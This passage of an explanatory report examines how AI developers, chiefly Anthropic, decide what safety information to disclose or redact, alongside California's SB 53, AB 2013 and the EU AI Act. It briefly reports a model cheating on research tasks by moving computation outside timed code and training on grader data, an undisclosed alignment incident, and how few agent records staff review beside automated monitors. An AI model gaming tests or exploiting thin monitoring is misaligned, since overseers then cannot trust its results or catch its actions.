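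Suppose four developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30, where a higher score is better. Readers know these four scores but not which developer got which. If all four stay silent, readers assume that each scored the average, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 can improve their reputations by publishing, so they do. The process then continues:

| Step | Scores still unpublished | What readers assume about a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
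|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | nobody |

Eventually, only the worst developer is silent, and readers know its score anyway. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, governments would not need to require disclosure.

It can stop early if disclosure has drawbacks. Suppose publishing a result is as bad for a developer as losing 25 points, because employees must check the result and rivals learn from it. The developer with 90 still publishes, since 90 minus 25 is 65, which is better than the 60 readers would otherwise assume. Readers then assume 50 for the other three. The developer with 70 would end up with only 45 by publishing, so it stays silent along with the two below it, even though its result is fairly good.

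*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) shows that unravelling can also stop if readers don't know whether the developer ran the test. Suppose 40 developers never ran the test and another 40 did, with ten at each of the four scores. Publishing is free again, but a developer can't prove that it has no result. The 20 developers with 90 and 70 publish. The silent group is made up of the 40 without a result, whose average quality is 60, plus the ten with 50 and the ten with 30, so its average is about 53. A developer with 50 therefore looks better if it stays silent.

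The amount of doubt makes a large difference. If only eight of the 80 had skipped the test, the developers that scored 50 would publish too, and readers would assume a score of about 39 for any developer that stayed silent. That is close to the worst score, much as Grossman and Milgrom predict.

### A test that vanishes from a system card

When a developer stops reporting a test that it reported for earlier models, readers have good reason to think it could have run the test again, because it already has the software and knows how to use it. This is closer to the case with eight developers than to the one with 40, so the omission looks worse than if the developer had never reported the test.

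But readers first have to decide what a bad result would be. On a test of research ability, a low score would disappoint customers, while a high score would worry people concerned about safety. If the score is missing, the first group could assume it was low and the second that it was high. The theory also assumes that publishing takes no effort and carries no risk, which isn't true here. For example, Anthropic had people check every top score of Mythos Preview on its research tasks. Detailed results on safeguards could also help people defeat them, so a developer may leave out even a good result.

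Anthropic said it dropped the tasks in April because they no longer separated recent models. If so, Mythos Preview must have scored about the same as its predecessors, which is most of the missing information. Readers can check such an explanation against the older cards. It is believable if the previous models were already near the maximum, and less so if they had plenty of room to improve.

### Fixed lists of tests

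A developer could spare readers much of this guesswork by committing in advance to a fixed list of tests and reporting all of them for each new model. Scores would then not affect which results appear. If the developer had to write "not run" and give a reason for any missing result, readers would no longer face the doubt in Dye's example. They could still suspect that the developer had skipped a test because it expected a bad result, but they would know which test to ask about.

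The list would also need to fix the test conditions. A developer that always reports the chip-program task but chooses the scaffold afterwards could report either 190× or 427× for Opus 4.6. The reports would stay comparable if the developer always gave the standard-scaffold result, with any experimental result beside it.

Fixed lists of tests become less useful as models improve, because scores near the maximum barely separate one model from the next. Developers would also spend time and computing power on results that reveal little. The tests may need repairs too. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on Anthropic's research tasks: moving the calculation outside the part of the program that the test timed, and finding the data the grader used and training on them. Anthropic excluded those attempts, but when a test's rules change to stop cheating, results from before and after the change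 are not quite comparable.

A long series under constant conditions would also add to cumulative disclosure, since rivals could measure the developer's progress more precisely.

A developer can limit the loss when it retires a test by reporting results on both the old and new tests for several models, and by announcing the retirement before it has the next model's results. Anthropic's change to CoBench allows only a limited comparison, because Mythos Preview is the only model with published scores on both CoBench and the older research tasks. Scores from one model can't show how a gain on one test corresponds to a gain on the other.

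## How Anthropic decides what to redact from its Risk Reports

Readers may not notice when Anthropic drops a test from a system card, but the company discloses when it has removed passages from a Risk Report. It writes a full version of each report and redacts some of it before publication. The rules for these redactions are in section 3.5 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

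### The written rules

The policy commits Anthropic to keeping redactions to a minimum and lists four reasons for making one:

- **Legal compliance:** export controls, national security restrictions or contracts with third parties may forbid disclosure.
- **Intellectual property:** this covers trade secrets, technical details of models and training methods, and other confidential business information.
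- **Public safety:** someone could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy:** the passage contains personal information about individuals.

Anthropic can also redact for reasons that aren't on the policy's list, because the list begins with the words "include but are not limited to". Amodei's proposal for outside reviews would stop a developer from removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The redaction rules have no such ban, although Anthropic promises in the policy that the reports will be "direct, candid, and informative".

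Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason, but warns that the reason will often be very general. The policy doesn't specify what a redaction mark should look like or whether it should show how much text is missing.

Anthropic gives the full report to its board, at least 200 employees, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. In a formal outside review, at least one reviewer must see each section, and Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It says it would not withhold a passage from reviewers merely because it was sensitive or might leak.

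The reviewers publish their opinion of the redactions. They assess the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text matters to any disagreement they have with the report. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Cost and size are two of the main inputs for outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic has described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in rough terms.

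An outside review is required if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic judged in August that its models had not crossed the threshold, so only a request from the Trust could have made a review of that month's report compulsory, however much Anthropic redacted.

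Several of these rules are new since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February:

| Subject | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for redacting | Four, on an open list | The same four, on an open list |
| Disclosing each redaction | No requirement | Required, with a brief reason where possible |
| Staff who get the full report | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 people |
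| Power to demand an outside review | None for the Trust | The Trust can demand one |
| Choice of reviewers | Anthropic consults the board and the Trust | The Trust must also approve the choice |
| Dividing a report between reviewers | Not mentioned | Allowed, if someone sees every section |
| Period covered | Up to publication | Up to a date no more than 30 days before publication |

Anthropic says it made the change for staff because some information is both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share across a growing company. The minimum of 200 is less than 4% of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic reported in October. The change weakens one of the policy's safeguards, which relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

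### From one general notice to marked gaps

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes protections against people using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to a notice on the second page, this version is redacted, and the full one has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". The notice doesn't include the number or location of the redactions.

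The first two reasons match the intellectual property and public safety grounds in the later policy. The third isn't in that policy, and a company could easily stretch it by calling almost any awkward result preliminary. But Anthropic didn't withhold all preliminary results. The public version includes an appendix of them from a trial of a newly discovered jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

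The public version also reveals how hard an earlier version of the safeguards was to defeat. Of 339 people who got past them on the first of eight dangerous questions, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an average of about 50 hours.

Later in 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to an internal review group and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance.

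METR had similar access to Anthropic's next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and came out in February 2026. METR received a version with five passages that are missing from the public one (METR, 2026). It published that number, so readers can easily check whether they have found every gap.

The first full Risk Report followed later that month. Its table of contents lists "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" between appendices on protection levels and on the security of model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. Readers can tell that Anthropic removed a whole appendix, but they can't see its title. The company was already marking redactions before its policy required it to.

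### What METR's two reviews add

In May 2026, METR published two reviews of the February report's section on automated research. The original review covers the text as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one covers the text as METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR recommends reading the original review.

The difference between them concerns the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic relied on to judge Opus 4.6. The February report said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had given answers that implied a higher risk before Anthropic followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

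The original review lists this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated review, METR doesn't criticize the presentation, because it assumes that Anthropic will fix the mistake. A reader who saw only the corrected report might never learn of the mistake, but METR kept both reviews public and listed the differences in an appendix, so readers can see what changed and why.

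METR also saw the survey questions, which had weaknesses that were not visible in the published summary. The most reassuring answer to the key question was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. The form also described the abilities in one table as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

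Other unpublished material supported Anthropic's case. The company showed METR analyses of how its staff used the model and examples of mistakes the model made. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, so Anthropic had not kept the material back because it was damaging. Anthropic's evidence alone still wouldn't have convinced METR that the risk was very low. METR agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field.

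None of this material counted as a redaction, because Anthropic had summarised its internal evidence instead of including it and then removing it. The section therefore had no specific redactions for METR to judge, and METR did not assess whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A reviewer who checks only the marked redactions can miss most of what a company has withheld.

METR's independence was also limited. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked both reviews before publication. It removed nothing, but it could have vetoed publication altogether, a power METR wants to end in future reviews. The policy's rules for formal outside reviews wouldn't allow such a veto, since they bar reviewers only from revealing confidential information.

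### The incident removed from the August report

Anthropic asked its own model to check the August 2026 Risk Report's section on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. According to The Next Web, an instance of Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code searched the draft for anything that misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it in the report.

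Claude began its review by acknowledging a conflict of interest, and called the section candid and largely faithful. It then made three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, so some test material had leaked into the training data. And Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account.

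Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it published the report anyway. The incident at issue in the third criticism stayed redacted, and The Next Web mentions no commitment to publish an account of it later.

An abstracted account might have said what kind of task the model was doing, what it did wrong and how staff found out, without naming systems or describing a weakness that others could exploit. It is hard to judge from outside whether that was possible here. Even a general description can let people who already know some of the facts identify the event, and a model with broad access to company records may not be good at predicting what outsiders could work out. Still, all four reasons Anthropic lists apply to particular details, and a short summary can often leave those out.

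Readers also learned more from Claude's review than they would have from a redaction mark, which would have shown only that something was missing. The review revealed that the omitted material concerned an important alignment incident. It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

### Whether Anthropic checks passages against earlier releases

Version 3.4 of the policy does not require Anthropic to consider what a passage would reveal in combination with what it has already published before deciding whether to redact it. The policy does require Anthropic to discuss the previous Risk Report in each new one, but only to explain where its safeguards have changed and whether its earlier decisions still look reasonable.

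The company's staff may do this anyway. The policy lets them redact a harmless figure on intellectual property grounds if combining it with another would expose a trade secret, and a detail on public safety grounds if it would complete a method of attack. But it leaves it to whoever reviews the draft to notice the connection.

Outside reviewers are unlikely to catch it. The policy asks them to review the redactions that Anthropic has made, but doesn't ask them to look for published text that it should have withheld. If Anthropic divides a report between several reviewers, two passages that reveal something together may go to different people.

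The monitoring details in the August report show how this can happen. thezvi reports that automated monitors check what Claude does inside the company, and that staff then read around 50 records of its work each week. Readers can combine this with Anthropic's separate figure of about 30,000 agents working at any one time. If each task took an agent eight hours, the agents would finish about 630,000 tasks a week, and staff would read roughly one in 12,600.

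The eight hours is an assumption, and the two figures may not cover the same work. The result also doesn't measure the chance that bad behaviour goes unnoticed, because automated monitors pick out the most suspicious cases for staff to read. But it gives an idea of how much Anthropic depends on those monitors, which neither figure does alone. Anthropic may well have been right to publish both, since the public has good reason to want to know this. A rule on combinations would at least make the company consider whether to publish both.

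OpenAI and Google DeepMind had looser redaction rules in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company redact or summarise its published test results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 mainly covers what the company would tell governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk, subject to confidentiality and the protection of proprietary information.

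| Rule | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for withholding | Four, on an open list | Intellectual property and safety, as examples | Confidential, proprietary or sensitive information |
| Must disclose each redaction | Yes | No | No |
| Must compare with earlier releases | No | No | No |

Both companies revise their frameworks from time to time, so this comparison holds only for those versions.

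An outside reviewer can partly make up for weak rules. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore tell how much the redactions matter to those conclusions without seeing what was removed. However, the statement doesn't cover passages that are unimportant to METR's conclusions, and these could still matter to a rival.

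### What a redaction mark reveals

A redaction mark shows that the company withheld something, and the mark's position suggests the subject. The appendix missing from the February report comes between two on protections and security, so it may cover something similar, though the list of all Claude models is also nearby. If the company gives a reason for the redaction, that narrows the possibilities further, since a passage removed for privacy is unlikely to describe a training method.

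Some redaction marks also reveal the length of the text they hide. Suppose a company publishes the sentence "we trained the model on ▇▇▇▇▇ chips", with a black bar exactly as wide as the hidden number. If the bar has room for five digits, a reader can tell that the company used between 10,000 and 99,999 chips. A fixed-size label avoids this. In the February contents list, the redacted appendix and the one after it both start on page 100, so the label takes up less than a page, but the original appendix could have been one paragraph or 20 pages.

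Readers can learn more from a series of reports with marked redactions than from a single one. If an appendix stays redacted in three reports and appears in the fourth, readers can infer that it stopped being sensitive at about that time. If a new redaction appears in a section that Anthropic had previously published in full, they can compare the versions to see what the company might have added. This is a real drawback of marking redactions, and it gives a company some reason to prefer unmarked omissions.

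For accountability, though, an unmarked omission is worse than a marked one. When a gap is marked, readers can ask about it, reviewers can judge the reason for it, and the company has to defend the omission. The mark also removes the doubt in Dye's example about whether a silent developer has anything to publish. Readers still shouldn't assume the worst about a marked passage, because a company can have legitimate reasons to hide even good news.

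The contents list in the February report jumps from section 4.5.2.7, on the security of model weights, to section 4.5.2.9. The gap is unmarked, so readers can't tell from the list whether Anthropic deleted a section or just misnumbered one.

Some omissions leave no trace because the company doesn't know about them. The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and The Next Web puts the traffic at around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

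In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic told readers that some users had access without the filters and that it vetted those users manually. The August report shows that outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker. A reader has to compare the two reports to see that the 2025 description did not cover everyone who had unfiltered access.

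The policy also lets Anthropic leave out some information without marking a redaction. The August report covers events up to 15 July, so it could leave out anything from the 30 days before publication. Anthropic can also leave out an internal model if it decides that the model's risks don't significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

thezvi thought better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because it disclosed alarming problems that the company could have kept quiet. But he made this conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". Testing that condition would take someone with access to the company's records who looks for what is missing from the full report as well as from the public one. Claude's review was an attempt at this, though a brief one by an interested party. The Trust could have asked an outside reviewer to do the same for the August report,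 but it had not done so when the report came out.

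## What disclosure laws in California and Europe allow developers to withhold

Anthropic wrote its own redaction rules and can change them. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to publish safety documents. It also lists the grounds on which they may remove passages.

### What developers must publish under SB 53

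SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

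| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Reviewed at least yearly, with material changes published and justified within 30 days | The public |
| Basic report on a model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
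| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | In the same report | The public |
| Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |

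Under California's SB 53, a system card can serve as the public report on a model. The law doesn't require developers to publish a model's training compute, size or cost, so it gives outsiders few new inputs for their estimates. It mainly ensures that developers will keep publishing safety reports.

The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, must keep the summaries on internal use confidential. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments and, from 2030, undergo independent audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators dropped both requirements to address opponents' concerns.

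From 2027, the office must also publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require a similar report on internal use, so the public won't see those quarterly summaries even as an industry-wide aggregate.

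Anonymity may be weak when so few companies are covered. If the annual report gives a total of two incidents and a developer filed one of them, that developer can infer that a rival filed the other. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, but the law sets no minimum number of incidents or companies for publishing a total.

### Redacting a passage because of earlier ones

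A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. These are the only grounds allowed, whereas the list in Anthropic's policy is open-ended. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the removed text for five years.

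The California Legislature didn't require developers to send the full versions to anyone, and it created no procedure for challenging a redaction. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant document. The five-year rule should ensure that the redacted text still exists then.

SB 53 doesn't mention what a passage might reveal in combination with earlier ones. Suppose the company in the chip-hours example plans to give its total of 50 million in a safety report. Combined with the ratio it announced in March, the total would reveal that its new model took 40 million chip-hours. If that figure is a trade secret, the company has a good argument for redacting the total, because redacting it is the only way to protect the secret now that the ratio is public.

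The company would find that redaction awkward to justify. If it explained that the total would reveal the new model's compute when combined with the March ratio, rivals would know which number to look for. It could probably write only that it had removed a figure on computing to protect a trade secret, and readers couldn't judge whether the combination was real. Almost any number can be combined with something, so a company could misuse the argument to remove figures that are merely embarrassing.

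SB 53 also permits such redactions but does not require anyone to look for dangerous combinations. A developer that overlooks the March ratio breaks no rule by publishing the total. The redaction rule covers only documents published to comply with the law, so it does not apply when an executive mentions the total in an interview.

### Legal thresholds as clues to compute

A developer can reveal something about its compute by acknowledging that a law applies to it. Suppose a company that has never discussed its compute publishes a report on a new model and says that SB 53 requires the report. If the company is right, the model took more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, that is equivalent to at least 70 million H100-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour.

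The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model, its term for a foundation model, poses systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same calculation, that is about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million.

Readers can learn more by combining the two thresholds. If a developer acknowledges that its model is above the European threshold but says it is below California's, the model's training compute is between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. That tenfold range is almost as narrow as the ninefold range that Epoch AI labels "confident". If the developer then announces that its next model took five times as much compute, readers can calculate a range for that model too.

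SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started to train a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. A large company with no such model on the market might therefore reveal that it is training one by saying that the law requires it to publish a framework. A private company that acknowledges being a large frontier developer also reveals that its group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

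These inferences hold only if the developer acknowledges a legal duty. A framework or system card alone does not show that a model exceeded the compute threshold, because many companies publish these documents voluntarily. The leading developers did so before SB 53 required it. A company might also follow the rules for a model below the threshold because it is unsure how much compute it used, wants to look responsible, or prefers one procedure for all its models.

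The two laws also count compute differently. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that adds a little training to an old model must count the old model's compute as well, so passing 10²⁶ operations doesn't show that it has just completed a huge run. The European Commission's guidelines also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, so a model could be over the European threshold even if its own training run was well below it.

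A model's systemic-risk status in Europe is also less directly tied to compute. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is under 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer can argue that a model over the threshold shouldn't be classified as one. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but a model's presence or absence there doesn't prove which side of the threshold its compute was on.

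Evidence that a developer has passed a compute threshold adds little for the best-known companies. xAI published a safety framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, but Epoch AI had already estimated that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such evidence is more informative about a company whose compute nobody has been able to estimate.

It may become easier to check which developers California's law covers. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who meets them. Outsiders can't easily verify compute unless developers publish more about it. A definition based on something more visible, such as revenue, would be easier to verify and would reveal less about training.

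### Public and confidential information in the EU

Under SB 53, a developer writes a public document and removes what it considers sensitive. The AI Act relies more on giving different information to different audiences. The public gets a summary of the content used to train a model. Firms that build the model into their own products get technical information that helps them use it safely and legally. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request much fuller documentation.

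The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, contains a Model Documentation Form that marks who should receive each item:

| Information | The public | Downstream firms | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and main sources of training data | In summary | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | No | As a range | As a figure |
| Training compute | No | No | Yes |
| Energy used in training | No | No | Yes |

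The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets they receive, to request only the information they strictly need and to keep it secure. A developer can therefore tell the AI Office how much compute it used for training without publishing the figure. For the riskiest models, developers that have signed the Code's safety chapter also send the office full risk reports. They publish summaries when doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards if published.

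In the public summary, developers report the amount of text they trained a model on in one of three broad bands: less than 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A downstream firm can combine this with the parameter range to roughly check compute. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B predates the rules but illustrates the calculation. Its 405 billion parameters would fall in the 100 to 500 billion band, and its 15.6 trillion tokens in the top band. Using the lowest value of each band in the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than six times as high.

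In this case, the bands hide the figure well. The firm would learn more from the model's legal status, since a model over the European threshold must have taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. For a mixture-of-experts model, the bands would be even less useful to the firm, because the form gives the total number of parameters, while the formula uses only the number active for each token.

The list of websites in the public summary is more detailed. Developers must normally name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. If they continue to train the model, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. A rival could compare two versions to look for websites that had become more important, although a website can also enter the list because the developer took less from others.

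These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to produce the documents for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it didn't commit to the documentation form, and Meta didn't sign. Both must still comply with the Act.

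Public disclosure has started slowly. In 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues accused big developers of skirting a mandate to be open about their training data. Outsiders can check whether a public summary exists and follows the template, but only the authorities that receive the confidential documentation can check whether it is complete.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, which include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned the data. Developers can give the number of data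 points as a general range.

AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022 and exempts a few uses, such as national security. As Hattingh notes, it has no exemption for trade secrets. That makes it a stronger test than SB 53 of how far a state can force developers to disclose commercial information.

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a limited summary of its data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. The company then asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. The company argued that rivals who knew its sources would quickly acquire any they were missing.

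Outsiders who knew a model's parameter count could also calculate its training compute from a precise dataset size, but a broad range would help them much less.

xAI made three constitutional arguments: that California was taking its property without compensation, that it was compelling the company to speak, and that the law was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the request on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue and that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that the company had written mostly about the industry in general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

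A company in this position has to describe its secrets well enough to prove that they exist, without giving them away. It can do this because courts can restrict who sees the evidence. xAI itself pointed out that courts have issued orders protecting AI training data in other cases. xAI can present more specific evidence as this case continues.

xAI did somewhat better on compelled speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives customers information about products they might use. Such a law has to directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" of xAI winning this argument, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law. On vagueness, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

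xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In support of California, the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label. It adds that xAI has already published one and is still in business. This is a fair answer to the company's warnings of economic devastation, but xAI's concern is that California will find its short summary inadequate and demand more.

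On 9 November 2026 the same appeals court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026), the court allowed the state to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked a requirement to report emissions by independent suppliers and customers. Most of AB 2013 resembles the part the court allowed, because it concerns the developer's own choices. But xAI could argue that some topics, such as who owns a dataset or holds rights in it, require information about other people.

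*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even if xAI loses this appeal, its lawsuit can continue.

### Secret combinations of known facts

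A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A novel combination of public information can qualify, as a federal court in California recognised in *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems*, a 2006 decision that xAI relies on.

For example, a developer might train a model on ten datasets that anyone can download. Its secret would be which ten it chose out of thousands and in what proportions it mixed them. If AB 2013 makes the developer list its sources, rivals learn which datasets it chose but not necessarily the proportions, because a high-level summary can leave them out.

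A combination secret is safe as long as outsiders don't know which public parts the company combined. The mosaic effect differs because outsiders can combine the parts themselves. In the chip-hours example, the company itself published both parts, and anyone who notices them can do the arithmetic.

Trade-secret law gives little protection to information that others can readily work out by proper means. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes such information, and it treats reverse engineering and independent derivation as proper means. California's definition has no such exclusion, so a fact might remain a secret there until somebody works it out. But a rival accused of stealing the secret can argue in its defence that the information was readily available.

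The order of publication therefore matters. Before the June report comes out, the 40 million chip-hours can be a trade secret, which the company can protect by withholding the total. Once both figures are public, anyone can calculate the 40 million in one step, and the company would struggle to justify removing it from a later document.

Most outsiders' estimates are less certain than that. If Epoch AI uses satellite images, leaks and assumptions about utilisation to estimate a model's compute to within a factor of three, the exact figure isn't readily available in the same sense, and a rival might still find it valuable. A developer can therefore reasonably claim that a number is secret even after others have published estimates of it, but the claim weakens as those estimates become more accurate.

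Companies may also find it harder to protect clues than complete secrets. Hattingh argues that xAI can't prove an outright taking of its property just by showing that a disclosure gives clues to its secrets or partly reveals them. SB 53's wording is more favorable to developers. If a clue would complete a calculation that reveals a secret, redacting the clue may be "necessary to protect" the secret, even though the clue isn't one.

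### The risk that trade-secret claims empty the laws

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Hattingh (2025) examined it and three similar state bills in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. He argued that companies could use trade-secret claims to withhold the information that the laws are meant to provide. Almost anything secret and commercially useful might qualify as a trade secret, including test procedures, the amount of compute, and even whether a developer is pursuing a certain capability.

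In Hattingh's example, a developer invents an efficient new safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description of the test. Readers would know that the company had tested its model but not whether the test was any good. Hattingh also expects some companies to claim trade secrecy when their real motive is to avoid criticism. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after a dispute, so the redaction stands until then.

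He proposed barring companies from using trade secrecy to remove information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and allowing the state to examine and contest redactions. Neither proposal is in the final version of SB 53. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a redaction that gives readers a false impression. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and outsiders would have trouble proving a violation without seeing the missing text.

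Developers reply that secrecy supports innovation. xAI argues that companies won't spend heavily on finding better data if they have to give competitors a guide to it. It also claims that consumers care about how well a model works and that only rivals have the expertise to use details about datasets. The first argument has some force because a list of valuable sources is easy to copy. The second is weaker because researchers can use the same details to look for bias or check whether a model trained on its test questions, then explain their findings to everyone else. Bernal thought xAI's claim about consumers strained credulity.

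Hattingh's proposals would leave much of the developers' protection in place. A company could still make the first decision about each redaction and remove dangerous details on public safety grounds. Combinations would be harder to handle, because the state would have to compare each disputed passage with everything else the company had published. The state could require the developer to identify in confidence which other passages combine with the disputed one, so that an official could check the calculation without showing it to rivals.

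Legislators may find it hard to add such a check later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could not freely disclose pesticide data that Monsanto submitted under a promise of secrecy, though it could disclose data submitted without one. Hattingh warns that broad exemptions in early AI laws could lead developers to expect lasting secrecy, and that courts might then make states compensate them for ending it.

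## How official statistics limit what repeated releases reveal

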